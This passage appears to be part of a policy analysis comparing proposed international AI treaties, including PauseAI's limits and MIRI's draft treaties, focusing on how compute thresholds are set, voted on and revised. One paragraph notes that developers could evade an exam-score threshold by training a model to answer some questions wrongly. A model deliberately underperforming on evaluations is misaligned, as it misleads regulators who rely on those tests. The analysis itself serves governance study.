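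A developer who wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore say, perhaps honestly, that the model wasn't expected to exceed GPT-4. The agency would have to show otherwise before training began. If it couldn't, the only clear rule left would be the FLOP limit, which would loosen each year.

The named model also becomes a less reliable benchmark over time. OpenAI changed GPT-4 several times under the same name, and better tools and prompts can make even an unchanged model more capable, so the parties would need to agree on which version they meant and under what conditions to test it. They would also need a preserved copy, since OpenAI could withdraw the model. Finally, they would have to decide whether a new model "exceeds" GPT-4 if it is better at programming but worse at history.

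PauseAI (2025) dropped the comparison with GPT-4 in the version of 4 February 2025. The ability test now covers models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about that at its release, so the level is roughly the same, but the test no longer requires access to an old model. The parties could write the questions and test conditions into an annex, and any laboratory could repeat the test.

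An exam score has other weaknesses, though. Developers could keep a model under 86% by leaving subjects out of its training data or training it to answer some questions wrongly. A model could also be dangerous because it can work competently on its own for long periods, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. And a model can't be scored until it exists, so the regulator has to predict the score before training, much as with GPT-4.

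PauseAI made this change in under four months by editing its own page, and left the parameter and FLOP limits as they were. Under a treaty, the same change would need a revision procedure, and neither version of the proposal includes one.

### Slowing progress instead of lowering the limit

PauseAI recognises that its numbers will go out of date. In both versions, it warns that better hardware and algorithms may one day let people train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. But its remedy is to slow that progress by having governments consider limiting advances in chips and the publication of more efficient training methods and improvements in how models run.

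This approach reduces g in the drift formula from the first section but does not change C. If limits on publication cut the yearly rate from 3 to 1.5, a fixed cap would become 7.6 times looser over five years instead of 243 times. An infrequent or slow revision procedure would then be far less harmful. Limits on hardware do not change g, but they keep computation expensive, so fewer people can reach the cap.

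There is good reason to want this in addition to a falling cap, which could become hard to enforce. If the parties lowered PauseAI's limit by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over six years. One A100 running at full speed could perform that much computation in about a year. Enforcing such a cap could mean monitoring small computers, and Barnett and colleagues give the technology for monitoring consumer hardware a low readiness rating, which they use for measures without working prototypes.

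It is uncertain whether a publication ban would slow progress enough. PauseAI compares it to existing bans on illegal pornography, but a training method can be a short idea that several teams find independently. Companies would also keep using methods they discovered internally. A ban would leave the experts who advise on revising the threshold with less published evidence of how quickly methods were improving, so a government that wanted to keep the existing threshold could more easily claim that nothing had changed. If the parties restricted publication, they would need to require developers to report new methods to the technical body in confidence.

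### Whether lowering a limit is easier than raising it

Neither PauseAI nor the executive summary of *A Narrow Path* sets different voting rules for lowering and raising a limit. Both still make it hard to justify larger training runs. The main goal of *A Narrow Path* is to prevent superintelligence from being built for at least 20 years, so a government that wished to loosen a threshold earlier would have to explain why this didn't endanger that goal. This obstacle is political, and a future treaty would have to make it a rule.

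PauseAI is much stricter, allowing developers to train above its limits only if safety "can be guaranteed", and it accepts that this may never happen. The agency could also be stricter without changing any number. Because it would approve individual training runs of models above, say, a billion parameters, it could refuse a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that it considered dangerous. This would be quick and need no vote among states. But PauseAI gives no grounds for refusing a run that stays within all the limits, so a refusal might not survive a legal challenge from a developer who argued that the run was allowed.

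The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* also uses 10^25 FLOP, to mark the frontier beyond which a model's abilities and safety are unknown. It would raise the threshold once people considered the models at or above that level safe. The gap between a rising threshold and a falling one grows quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the growth in training computation for top models at 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. After two years, a threshold that rose with the largest runs would stand at about 2 × 10^26, while one cut threefold each year to hold ability constant would stand at 1.1 × 10^24, more than 180 times lower. Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule that directs attention to unfamiliar models, but it would be a mistake for a ban, because evidence that one model is safe doesn't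 show that the next model of the same size will be, particularly if it uses better methods.

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign the treaty. By the February 2025 version, it wanted a faster process that was "impervious to vetoes by any single country" and involved both the United States and China. It applied this protection from vetoes only to making the treaty, not to later changes in the limits. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a state that couldn't veto the treaty could still refuse a lower limit for itself.

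## Proposals that leave the number to protocols or safety institutes, 2024 to March 2025

PauseAI, like Miotti and Wasil before it, published exact limits with no working rule for changing them. Two other proposals from the same period set no number and focus on who would choose one. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges leaves the choice to a later agreement among states, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves it to the government institutes that already test AI models.

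### General duties first, details later

A framework convention is a treaty in which states accept general duties first and settle the details later, in separate agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, write that such a treaty normally has three kinds of clause: those that set objectives, those that make broad commitments, and those that create bodies to keep the negotiations going, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The commitments, for instance to take "measures" against a problem, bind the parties even when they are vague. As a rule, only parties to the convention can join its protocols, but they don't have to join all of them.

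The Montreal Protocol belongs to a treaty of this kind, signed in Vienna in 1985. The treaty contains general duties to protect the ozone layer, and the protocol sets the cuts in ozone-depleting substances.

One advantage of this form for a compute limit is that states can put the number in a protocol and replace it without reopening the convention. The number will go out of date as training methods improve, but the convention's duty to prevent dangerous training won't. Villalobos and Maas make a similar argument about AI in general. They argue that states rarely manage to amend large treaties, so a single detailed treaty, perhaps negotiated in a hurry, could fix the rules for decades. They also worry that the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety while China led a rival one among countries that felt excluded. A compute cap in only one of these treaties would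 leave the other group free to train larger models. A vague convention could keep both groups in the same negotiation while they argued about the number.

Leaving the number to a later protocol can delay it by years. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Cartagena Protocol 10 years after the convention on biological diversity. For a compute limit, even three years would mean a 27-fold change at the threefold yearly rate. States can move faster, as they did on ozone, where they agreed on the protocol less than three years after the convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the deadlock is still there when they start on the protocol.

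They therefore recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention itself should contain detailed duties and a way to verify them. For everything else, it should list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with a deadline for each, so that the conference starts with an agenda. If full verification is not politically feasible, the convention should at least set up a basic system that the conference can develop without waiting for a protocol.

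A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences, and Villalobos and Maas suggest none. The convention could set a provisional compute cap that applies until a protocol replaces it. A low cap would give states that want to train large models a reason to negotiate quickly, whereas without a cap they would gain from delay.

### Limits defined by risk

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, worked out such a convention for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They list nine potential protocols, lettered A to I:

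- A to C deal with access to AI, global public goods and the sharing of benefits.
- D to G deal with public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military use.
- H and I deal with legitimate decision-making and with worldwide debate about future AI.

A compute limit would come from Protocol D, the only one they develop in detail. They want states to negotiate it early because the harm could be catastrophic and could come within a few years, and because all states share an interest in avoiding it. Protocol D sorts AI systems into four tiers:

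| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Two | Manageable | Licence holders, under common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards lower the risk |

Despite its name, the "tolerable" tier would bar companies and single governments from building the systems it covers. The tiers contain no FLOP figures, and three bodies would share the work of supplying them. A council would make the political decisions, including setting the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would assess the risk of each type of model, using capability tests and proxies such as training computation and parameter counts. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

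The council might decide, for example, that a yearly chance of catastrophe above one in 10,000 was unacceptable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give this as the usual limit for severe core damage in a nuclear plant, though a council would surely want a lower one for a global disaster. The commission might then find that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP exceed the limit. A year later, after better methods had spread, it might find that models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP do too. The FLOP figure corresponding to the council's risk limit would have fallen, although the limit itself had not changed.

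Separating the two decisions would let governments argue openly about how much danger to accept, without any of them having to give up its position for the number to fall. The number could also rise, because the commission would consider improvements in safety as well as in capability. Where scientists disagreed, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. For the rate of algorithmic progress, that would be the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range. A 10^24 cap would then fall to a little under 4 × 10^22 after two years, instead of the 1.1 × 10^23 that the threefold rate implies. Developers who thought this excessive would have a reason to pay for better measurements.

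Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't say whether a new assessment by the commission would change the legal limit by itself or need the council's approval. The commission would update its assessments "on an ongoing basis", but its role toward the council and the agency is to give advice and recommendations. An automatic change could take only days, whereas a government that disliked the result could delay one that needed the council's approval. They also give no membership, voting rule or emergency procedure for the council, even though it would decide on amendments to the protocol. They call their recommendations preliminary and list how to measure safety, and who should do it, among the open questions.

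The plan only half follows the advice of Villalobos and Maas. It lists protocols, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the list illustrative, and they want the first protocols "as soon as possible" without setting a date. A state could sign the convention and endorse safe AI for all humanity without ever joining Protocol D. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group might adopt that protocol first, although they want it to apply to every country eventually.

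### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After reviewing other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues made their own in March 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of them worked, summarises it as a plan to pause AI when AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

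The compute threshold in this treaty would trigger oversight, not a ban. Developers of models above it would have to accept periodic tests by public bodies during training, as well as audits of their security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused. No international laboratory would be exempt.

The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. This would fill the Prohibition Treaty's gap on the unit of measurement. If an institute noticed developers moving computation from pre-training to later stages, it could propose counting those stages too, without any state having to amend anything.

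There are good reasons to use existing bodies. The Prohibition Treaty depends on an agency that its parties have yet to negotiate, whereas the institutes already had staff, working relationships with developers and experience of testing models together. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that institutes can write standards faster than the established international standards bodies, though with less legitimacy. They also point to national precedents. The US executive order of 2023 let the Secretary of Commerce revise its reporting threshold, and a vetoed Californian bill would have given a similar power to a state agency. The US precedent also shows a risk, because the Secretary lost this power when the government revoked the order.

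The treaty provisions contain no rule for how the institutes decide on a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the British institute wants to lower it to 3 × 10^24 and the American institute refuses. If the institutes decide by consensus, the threshold stays at 10^25. If they decide by majority, the others can outvote the American institute, but the US government would still have to enforce the result. If each institute sets the threshold for its own country, companies can move their training to wherever it is highest. Scholefield and colleagues also set no starting value, because they regard the right level as a question for further research. If the institutes disagreed at the outset, no model would be subject to the treaty's audits, whereas in most other drafts the existing threshold applies while the parties disagree.

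The rule for pausing has a similar gap. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. For many models, nobody will be able to show either. The British institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. If developers have to convince the institutes, any training run above the threshold may have to stop, which would make the threshold a ban in practice. If the institutes have to show that the risk is unacceptable, runs whose risk is uncertain can continue. A government needs to know which rule applies before it can judge how high the threshold should be.

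Some countries have no safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues mention a suggestion that regional institutes could help such countries with audits, but they don't include it in the treaty provisions or discuss whether a regional institute would have a say in setting the threshold. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The lack of a provision for countries without an institute is a serious omission, because Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

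### What happened to the institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (2024), the members called themselves "technical organisations".

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*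 (2026) explains that the document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing tests and making results comparable. It sets no limits for developers. The same page lists the ten original members, so China had still not joined.

That first document came twenty months after the network's launch. At the threefold yearly rate, a fixed threshold would have become about six times looser in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had asked the network for a threshold, and a treaty duty might have made it work faster. But advice on testing methods is much easier to agree on than a number that restricts one member's companies more than another's.

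Britain's AI Safety Institute, a directorate of a government department, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a month before Scholefield and colleagues published their proposal. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* connects the new name with a sharper focus on national security. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they add that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

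The American institute has changed more. By mid-2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a House committee had advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director resigned that July after three months, and the head of the government's standards agency took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

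Officials at the centre had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Meanwhile, other governments were founding institutes. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create one, but its scope was still unsettled when Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) wrote *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) says that one of the most important open choices is what should happen when the institute's researchers find a serious risk. A treaty that relied on national institutes would need all of them to have settled that question. It would also need a rule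 for counting the institutes. France already belongs to the network alongside the European Union, so one vote per institute would represent the French twice, and soon perhaps the Germans too.

### Whether national institutes could hold this power

The British institute's change of name proves little by itself, since the institute went on testing models afterward. Any body that sets a compute limit will also answer to governments in some way. A treaty would strengthen the institutes, because states would have to pass laws giving them a right of access to models, which the British institute now lacks.

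The reporting line to the White House matters more, because if staff take direction from a president's office, their vote on the threshold is in effect the president's, presented as a technical finding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid this problem by openly giving the political choice to a council and the risk estimates to a commission. Scholefield and colleagues give both to the institutes, so other countries couldn't tell whether a refusal to lower the number reflected evidence or industrial policy. They could judge this more easily if an institute published its reasons, but the American centre has stopped publishing.

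The treaty could reduce the danger by requiring each party to maintain an institute, protect its head from dismissal and publish the evidence behind every vote. Scholefield and colleagues propose none of these safeguards, which would be hard to enforce against a large country because the other parties could hardly replace its institute with one of their own. It would be safer to have the institutes make proposals and take measurements than to give them final authority. The two drafts of late 2025 create new international technical bodies instead.

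China's absence is harder to fix. The Chinese government could designate an existing organisation as its safety institute or found a new one, but under the treaty as written, that institute would help set the threshold for American companies. Congress and the Chinese government would both want to know how the institutes vote before agreeing to that.

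## The September 2025 draft: an agency that can act at once and a council that votes by majority

The next draft has a new international agency set the limit instead of national institutes. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty bans training above a set size and creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose head can change that size immediately. It is the earliest of the drafts to describe the whole process of changing the limit, from the first evidence to the final vote.

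The drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, and think a real treaty would plausibly keep such details out of its main text. They put the numbers in the articles only to make the draft feel more concrete. Several of the draft's legal difficulties come from placing them there.

### The limits

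Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training normally means training a model further after pre-training, but here it also includes any new training of a model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people from using those models, so it limits how far anyone may modify them. Article IV doesn't ban possession, so lowering its limits wouldn't outlaw existing models, though it would under the Prohibition Treaty.

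| What a developer or owner has | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted run above 10^22 FLOP | Government reports it to the agency before it starts, with all training code and supervised access to the data |
| Run below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Linked chips faster than 16 H100s | Must be in a declared facility that the agency monitors |

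The H100 is an NVIDIA chip about three times as fast as the A100. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If the agency cut the training cap to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to offset two years of threefold annual progress, the same cluster could reach it in about 80 days, so the cluster limit would have to fall too.

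The cluster limit was already changing before publication. Scher (2025), who later led the November 2025 draft, presented the work in progress that August in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and put the limit at about eight H100s. The published draft sets it at 16, twice the level that the book calls clearly safe, and the commentary acknowledges that the agency might have to lower it to eight.

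Article II specifies the units for counting compute, which the Prohibition Treaty left open. Developers must count either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they can't lower a run's count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. But the rule doesn't add successive runs together, so a developer could put one model through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of nine times the limit. Each run is large enough to require a report, so the agency would notice and could then propose a better definition.

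### Three organs

The agency has the same three organs as the body that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention:

- The Conference of the Parties includes every member state. It meets at least once a year and elects most of the Executive Council.
- The Executive Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms.
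- The Technical Secretariat is the agency's expert staff. The Council appoints its head, the Director-General, for four years.

Under Article III, only the Secretariat, acting through the Director-General, can propose a new threshold. A government that wants a different number must persuade the Director-General or propose an amendment to the treaty, so the Director-General's independence is very important. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. The September draft has no such rule, although it does protect the Director-General by requiring two thirds of the Council for a recall.

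### From a test result to a vote

Article XIII lets agency staff require tests of any model from a declared run, and the results "inform" whether the thresholds need revision. The article names no result that would oblige the Director-General to act, even if tests showed that a model legally trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP could do much of the work of an AI researcher. According to the commentary, the tests should show how much ability a given amount of training now produces, and the agency should also watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompts.

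The draft bans or controls most research that would make training more efficient, so the limit might need revision less often than under the other drafts. The drafters still expect some progress, and Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's "big question marks". The ban would reduce published evidence of that progress, as PauseAI's limits on publication would, but the agency receives the training code for reported runs. Developers don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP, so if a new method produced dangerous models at 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the agency would have to learn of it another way, such as from a whistleblower or a government's intelligence service.

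If the Director-General wanted to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the Council would normally vote first. But if "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can impose the new cap immediately for thirty days. This emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not other definitions. If the Director-General discovered that developers were splitting their post-training into many small runs, he or she couldn't immediately change the counting rule and would have to lower the post-training limit for everyone instead.

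The new cap would also apply to runs already under way. A developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, lawful when it began, would now be over the limit. On a plain reading of Article IV, the government would have to halt the run, which could resume only with the agency's approval. Under Article II, unauthorised training beyond the limits is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence, and Article XII lets other states respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort. The draft has no rule for runs that were lawful when they began, and it needs one because the consequences of ignoring the new cap could be so severe.

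The Director-General needs the Council's approval to keep the lower cap beyond thirty days. The members have 24 hours to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote. The lower cap stays if a majority of those "present and voting" accept it, and otherwise the old cap returns.

Article III doesn't require anyone to convene the Council within the thirty days. The drafters modelled the Council's decision-making on the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, which let any board member or the Director General request a meeting, but the draft omits this rule. A chair who disliked an emergency cut might therefore be able to let it lapse by not scheduling a vote.

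The agency also has a power that could make the emergency procedure unnecessary. If monitoring reveals worrisome abilities or behaviour, the agency can pause a reported training run "or class of training runs" until it considers them safe. An order pausing all runs above 3 × 10^23 FLOP would work much like a lower cap, but with no time limit and no Council vote. A government affected by such an order would surely object that it was in effect a threshold change. Article IV doesn't specify which organ may issue these orders. It lets governments appeal against slow reviews of their training runs, but provides no appeal against a pause.

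### How six states could set the limit

The Council's quorum is two thirds of its fifteen members, or ten. If only ten attend and all of them vote, six can set a limit that binds every party. If all fifteen vote, eight are needed. The commentary describes a slightly different rule, under which a change needs "a simple majority of Executive Council members". That would require eight votes regardless of attendance, but the article would presumably prevail over the commentary in a dispute.

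Fewer than six votes might be enough. The IAEA's rules count members who abstain as not voting. If the Council adopted the same rule and five of the ten members present abstained, three votes would be a majority.

The permanent members have no veto. The ten elected members can form a quorum without them, and if all fifteen vote, eight elected members are a majority even if all five permanent members oppose them. The United States and China, whose companies train most of the largest models, could therefore both lose a vote on how large those models may be. The November 2025 draft replaces majority voting with American and Chinese vetoes.

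Members who would lose a vote on an emergency cut can sometimes block it by staying away. If nine members support a cut and six oppose it, the cut passes when everyone attends. But if the six opponents stay away, the nine who remain are too few for a quorum, and the cut lapses after thirty days. The draft could prevent this by letting an emergency cut stand unless a majority voted to reject it, so that opponents would have to attend and win the vote to block it.

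The rule combines elements of two treaties. The 24-hour search for consensus appears in almost the same words in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the conference of all parties must try it before deciding by a two-thirds vote. That convention's Executive Council also needs two thirds of all its members for decisions of substance, which would be ten votes in a council of fifteen. The September draft follows the Statute of the IAEA, under which a majority of those present and voting decides most questions. The IAEA's board can decide, by simple majority, that further kinds of question need two thirds. The draft's Council probably couldn't do this for thresholds, because the draft requires an amendment for fundamental changes to voting procedures.

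It makes sense for the thresholds to be easy to lower. If the Secretariat has found a real danger, waiting for ten governments to agree could be disastrous, while an unnecessary cut mostly wastes money and time. But governments would think hard before joining, because a state that loses the vote has few options. To leave the treaty, it must give twelve months' notice and either hand over its monitored chip clusters or permanently disable them. Even then, other states may act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

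The drafters acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, but that the experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions or adapt quickly enough. They offer several alternatives, including a treaty that starts with only the United States and China.

### Carve-outs need more votes than a higher limit

The agency may allow exceptions, or carve-outs, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The Director-General must consider the activity safe, and two thirds of the Council must agree. Article IV doesn't specify whether this means two thirds of the votes cast or of the whole Council.

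| Members voting | Votes to change the limit for everyone | Votes for a carve-out, if two thirds of votes cast | Votes for a carve-out, if two thirds of the whole Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

On either reading, a carve-out needs more votes than a higher general limit. For example, a group of hospitals might want to train a model on medical scans with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If eight Council members vote for a carve-out and seven vote against, it fails. But if the Director-General proposed raising the general limit to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same eight members could approve it. The hospitals could then train their model, and anyone else could train a general-purpose model with the same amount of compute. Article IV allows a carve-out only if the Director-General finds it safe, but no article requires such a finding before the general limit is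 raised.

Because the Council can't propose a threshold of its own, a cautious Director-General would block the higher cap by refusing to propose it. But this safeguard depends on one person, and members who wanted a looser limit could insist on a more willing candidate at the next appointment.

The drafters were probably thinking of lowering thresholds when they wrote the majority rule. In their commentary on Article XIV, they defend a rigid amendment process as protection against "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". Yet a majority of the Council can relax a threshold without an amendment. The simplest fix would be to keep the majority vote for lowering thresholds and require two thirds to raise them. This would fit the drafters' suggestion that different definitions could have different procedures, depending on their impact and on how quickly technology might make them outdated.

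The drawback of this repair is that six states could pass a mistaken cut that might then take ten to reverse. The drafters warn of this kind of mistake, saying that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. The parties could reduce the risk by having each cut expire after a year or two unless the Council renewed it.

Article IV may also allow a developer to avoid the two-thirds vote. A party that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, but the run may resume "with approval from the ISIA" (the agency). The article doesn't specify which organ gives this approval or by what majority. On a literal reading, a developer who broke the limit first might need fewer votes to continue than one who had asked for a carve-out.

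### Emergency changes that raise the limit or keep coming back

Article III doesn't require emergency changes to be reductions, so one could also raise the cap. A government under attack from AI-assisted hackers could argue that it needed a larger model to defend itself, and that inaction was therefore the security risk. If the Director-General agreed, the cap could rise to 10^25 FLOP for thirty days. At the speed the commentary assumes, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about twelve days.

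The Council could later reject the higher cap, but a model trained under it would already exist, and the treaty wouldn't ban keeping or using that model unless it counted as superintelligence. A mistaken emergency cut to the cap does less lasting harm, because developers can resume their runs when it ends. The drafters would lose little by limiting the emergency power to cuts.

The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a change after it lapses. Twelve consecutive thirty-day orders would keep a limit in place for almost a year without the Council's approval. The Council could recall the Director-General, but that requires a two-thirds vote. If all fifteen members voted, six could block the recall of a Director-General who had ignored the other nine.

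Once the IAEA's board has adopted or rejected a proposal, it can't reconsider that proposal for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. Four months may be too long for AI, especially if new evidence of danger appears the day after a vote. A complete ban on reissuing orders would also be a problem, because Article III lets the Council only accept or reject a change. If the Director-General cut the cap to 10^22 FLOP and most members would have preferred 3 × 10^23, they would need a second proposal. A better rule might let the Director-General try again only with a milder cut or new evidence.

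### Which procedure applies to the numbers

The draft compares its thresholds to the inspection details of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which each country settled separately with the IAEA. The comparison suits a compute cap less well than it suits inspections, which can differ between countries. If each government had a separate agreement on the cap, any government could refuse a lower cap for itself.

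If negotiators moved the thresholds into an annex, which looks like a more suitable place for them, and changed nothing else, two procedures would apply to the same number. Article III lets the Conference of the Parties revise annexes on the Council's recommendation, so a government that opposed a change could insist on a vote of all the parties, who may meet only once a year. Six states could no longer bind everyone, but the agency would lose much of its speed.

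Leaving the numbers in the articles causes a different conflict. Article XIV defines an amendment as a revision to "the main body and Articles of the treaty", which would cover the 10^24 limit because it is in an article. But the same paragraph lets the Secretariat, with a Council majority, change "specific definitions and implementation methods", and Article IV expressly lets it modify the thresholds. Lawyers would probably give priority to these specific permissions, so an ordinary change to the limit wouldn't need an amendment.

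"Fundamental revisions to the purposes" of an article do need an amendment. Cutting the threshold to 3 × 10^23 FLOP would clearly leave the purpose of Article IV unchanged. Raising it to 10^27 would allow training runs more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and a party could reasonably claim that the ban no longer served its purpose. The draft has no test for the cases in between. Under Article XI, the dispute would go to the Executive Council, so the council would judge whether it had the power to approve the increase.

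The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* handles this better. It allows a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, lists the parts of the annexes that this procedure can't change, and lets the conference of all parties decide contested cases. However, the procedure is slow, taking about a year in total. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, governments have another 90 days to object, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties learn of its approval.

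The September draft's rules for amendments also contradict each other. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires every party to accept it. Under paragraph 5, an amendment that the Executive Council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. If 99 of 100 parties accepted an amendment and the last never replied, it would fail under paragraph 4 but could pass under paragraph 5.

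The wording of paragraph 5 is very close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for technical changes to annexes, but the drafters seem to have borrowed the rule without its restriction to technical matters. One could reconcile the paragraphs by reading paragraph 5 as an exception for amendments that the Council recommends. But if the drafters meant to follow the convention, silence should count as consent only for technical changes, and a real treaty would have to make this explicit.

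Under both paragraphs, a single objection defeats an amendment. The convention is more flexible about technical changes, since an objection only sends them to the conference, which can approve them by a two-thirds vote. The single-objection rule matters for the September draft because some of the draft's faults are in its voting procedures. If the parties ratified it as written and later wanted to require a two-thirds vote to raise the limit, any state that preferred the easier route could block the change.

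## The November 2025 draft: revision subject to American and Chinese vetoes

About two months after the September draft, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a new version in an academic paper. It keeps the same FLOP limits but lets either the United States or China block any lasting change to them. Under the September draft, a majority of the 15-member council could outvote both countries.

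### Two governments in place of fifteen

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues drops the conference of all parties as an organ and creates only two organs, an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions a review conference every three years, but amendments still need the Council's consensus. Other states may recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote on limits that bind them.

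One reason for this design is speed. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most responsive when few parties have to approve a change. Suppose, hypothetically, that each member has an 80% chance of accepting a particular cut, independently of the others. Under a consensus rule, the cut would pass 64% of the time with two members, 33% with five, and less than 4% with fifteen. If fifteen members decided by majority, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Real governments would look at the same evidence, so their votes wouldn't be independent. Still, a small council makes consensus workable, but a majority vote would be more likely to produce a decision.

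The other reason is that the agreement can't work without both powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the two could bring in nearly everyone else, partly by offering access to AI chips that countries outside the agreement couldn't buy. Neither government seems likely to join an agreement in which smaller states could outvote it on national security.

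The draft allows for more Council members, and Scher and colleagues expect states with significant power or leverage over AI development to ask for seats. Each new member would receive the same veto, making later revisions harder. MIRI now describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

### Whether silence counts as approval

Suppose the technical body wants to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and there is no emergency. Under Article III, the body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Because the Council decides by consensus, both governments would have to agree. But Article IV lets the body "modify" the thresholds through the Article III process, and Article XIV, as MIRI summarises it, lets the body update most definitions subject to a Council veto. On that wording, the lower cap would stand unless one government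 vetoed it.

The difference matters when a government would tolerate a lower cap but not approve it publicly. A Chinese leadership that didn't want to be seen endorsing an American idea might be in this position, as might an American president in an election year. The cap would then fall only if silence counted as consent.

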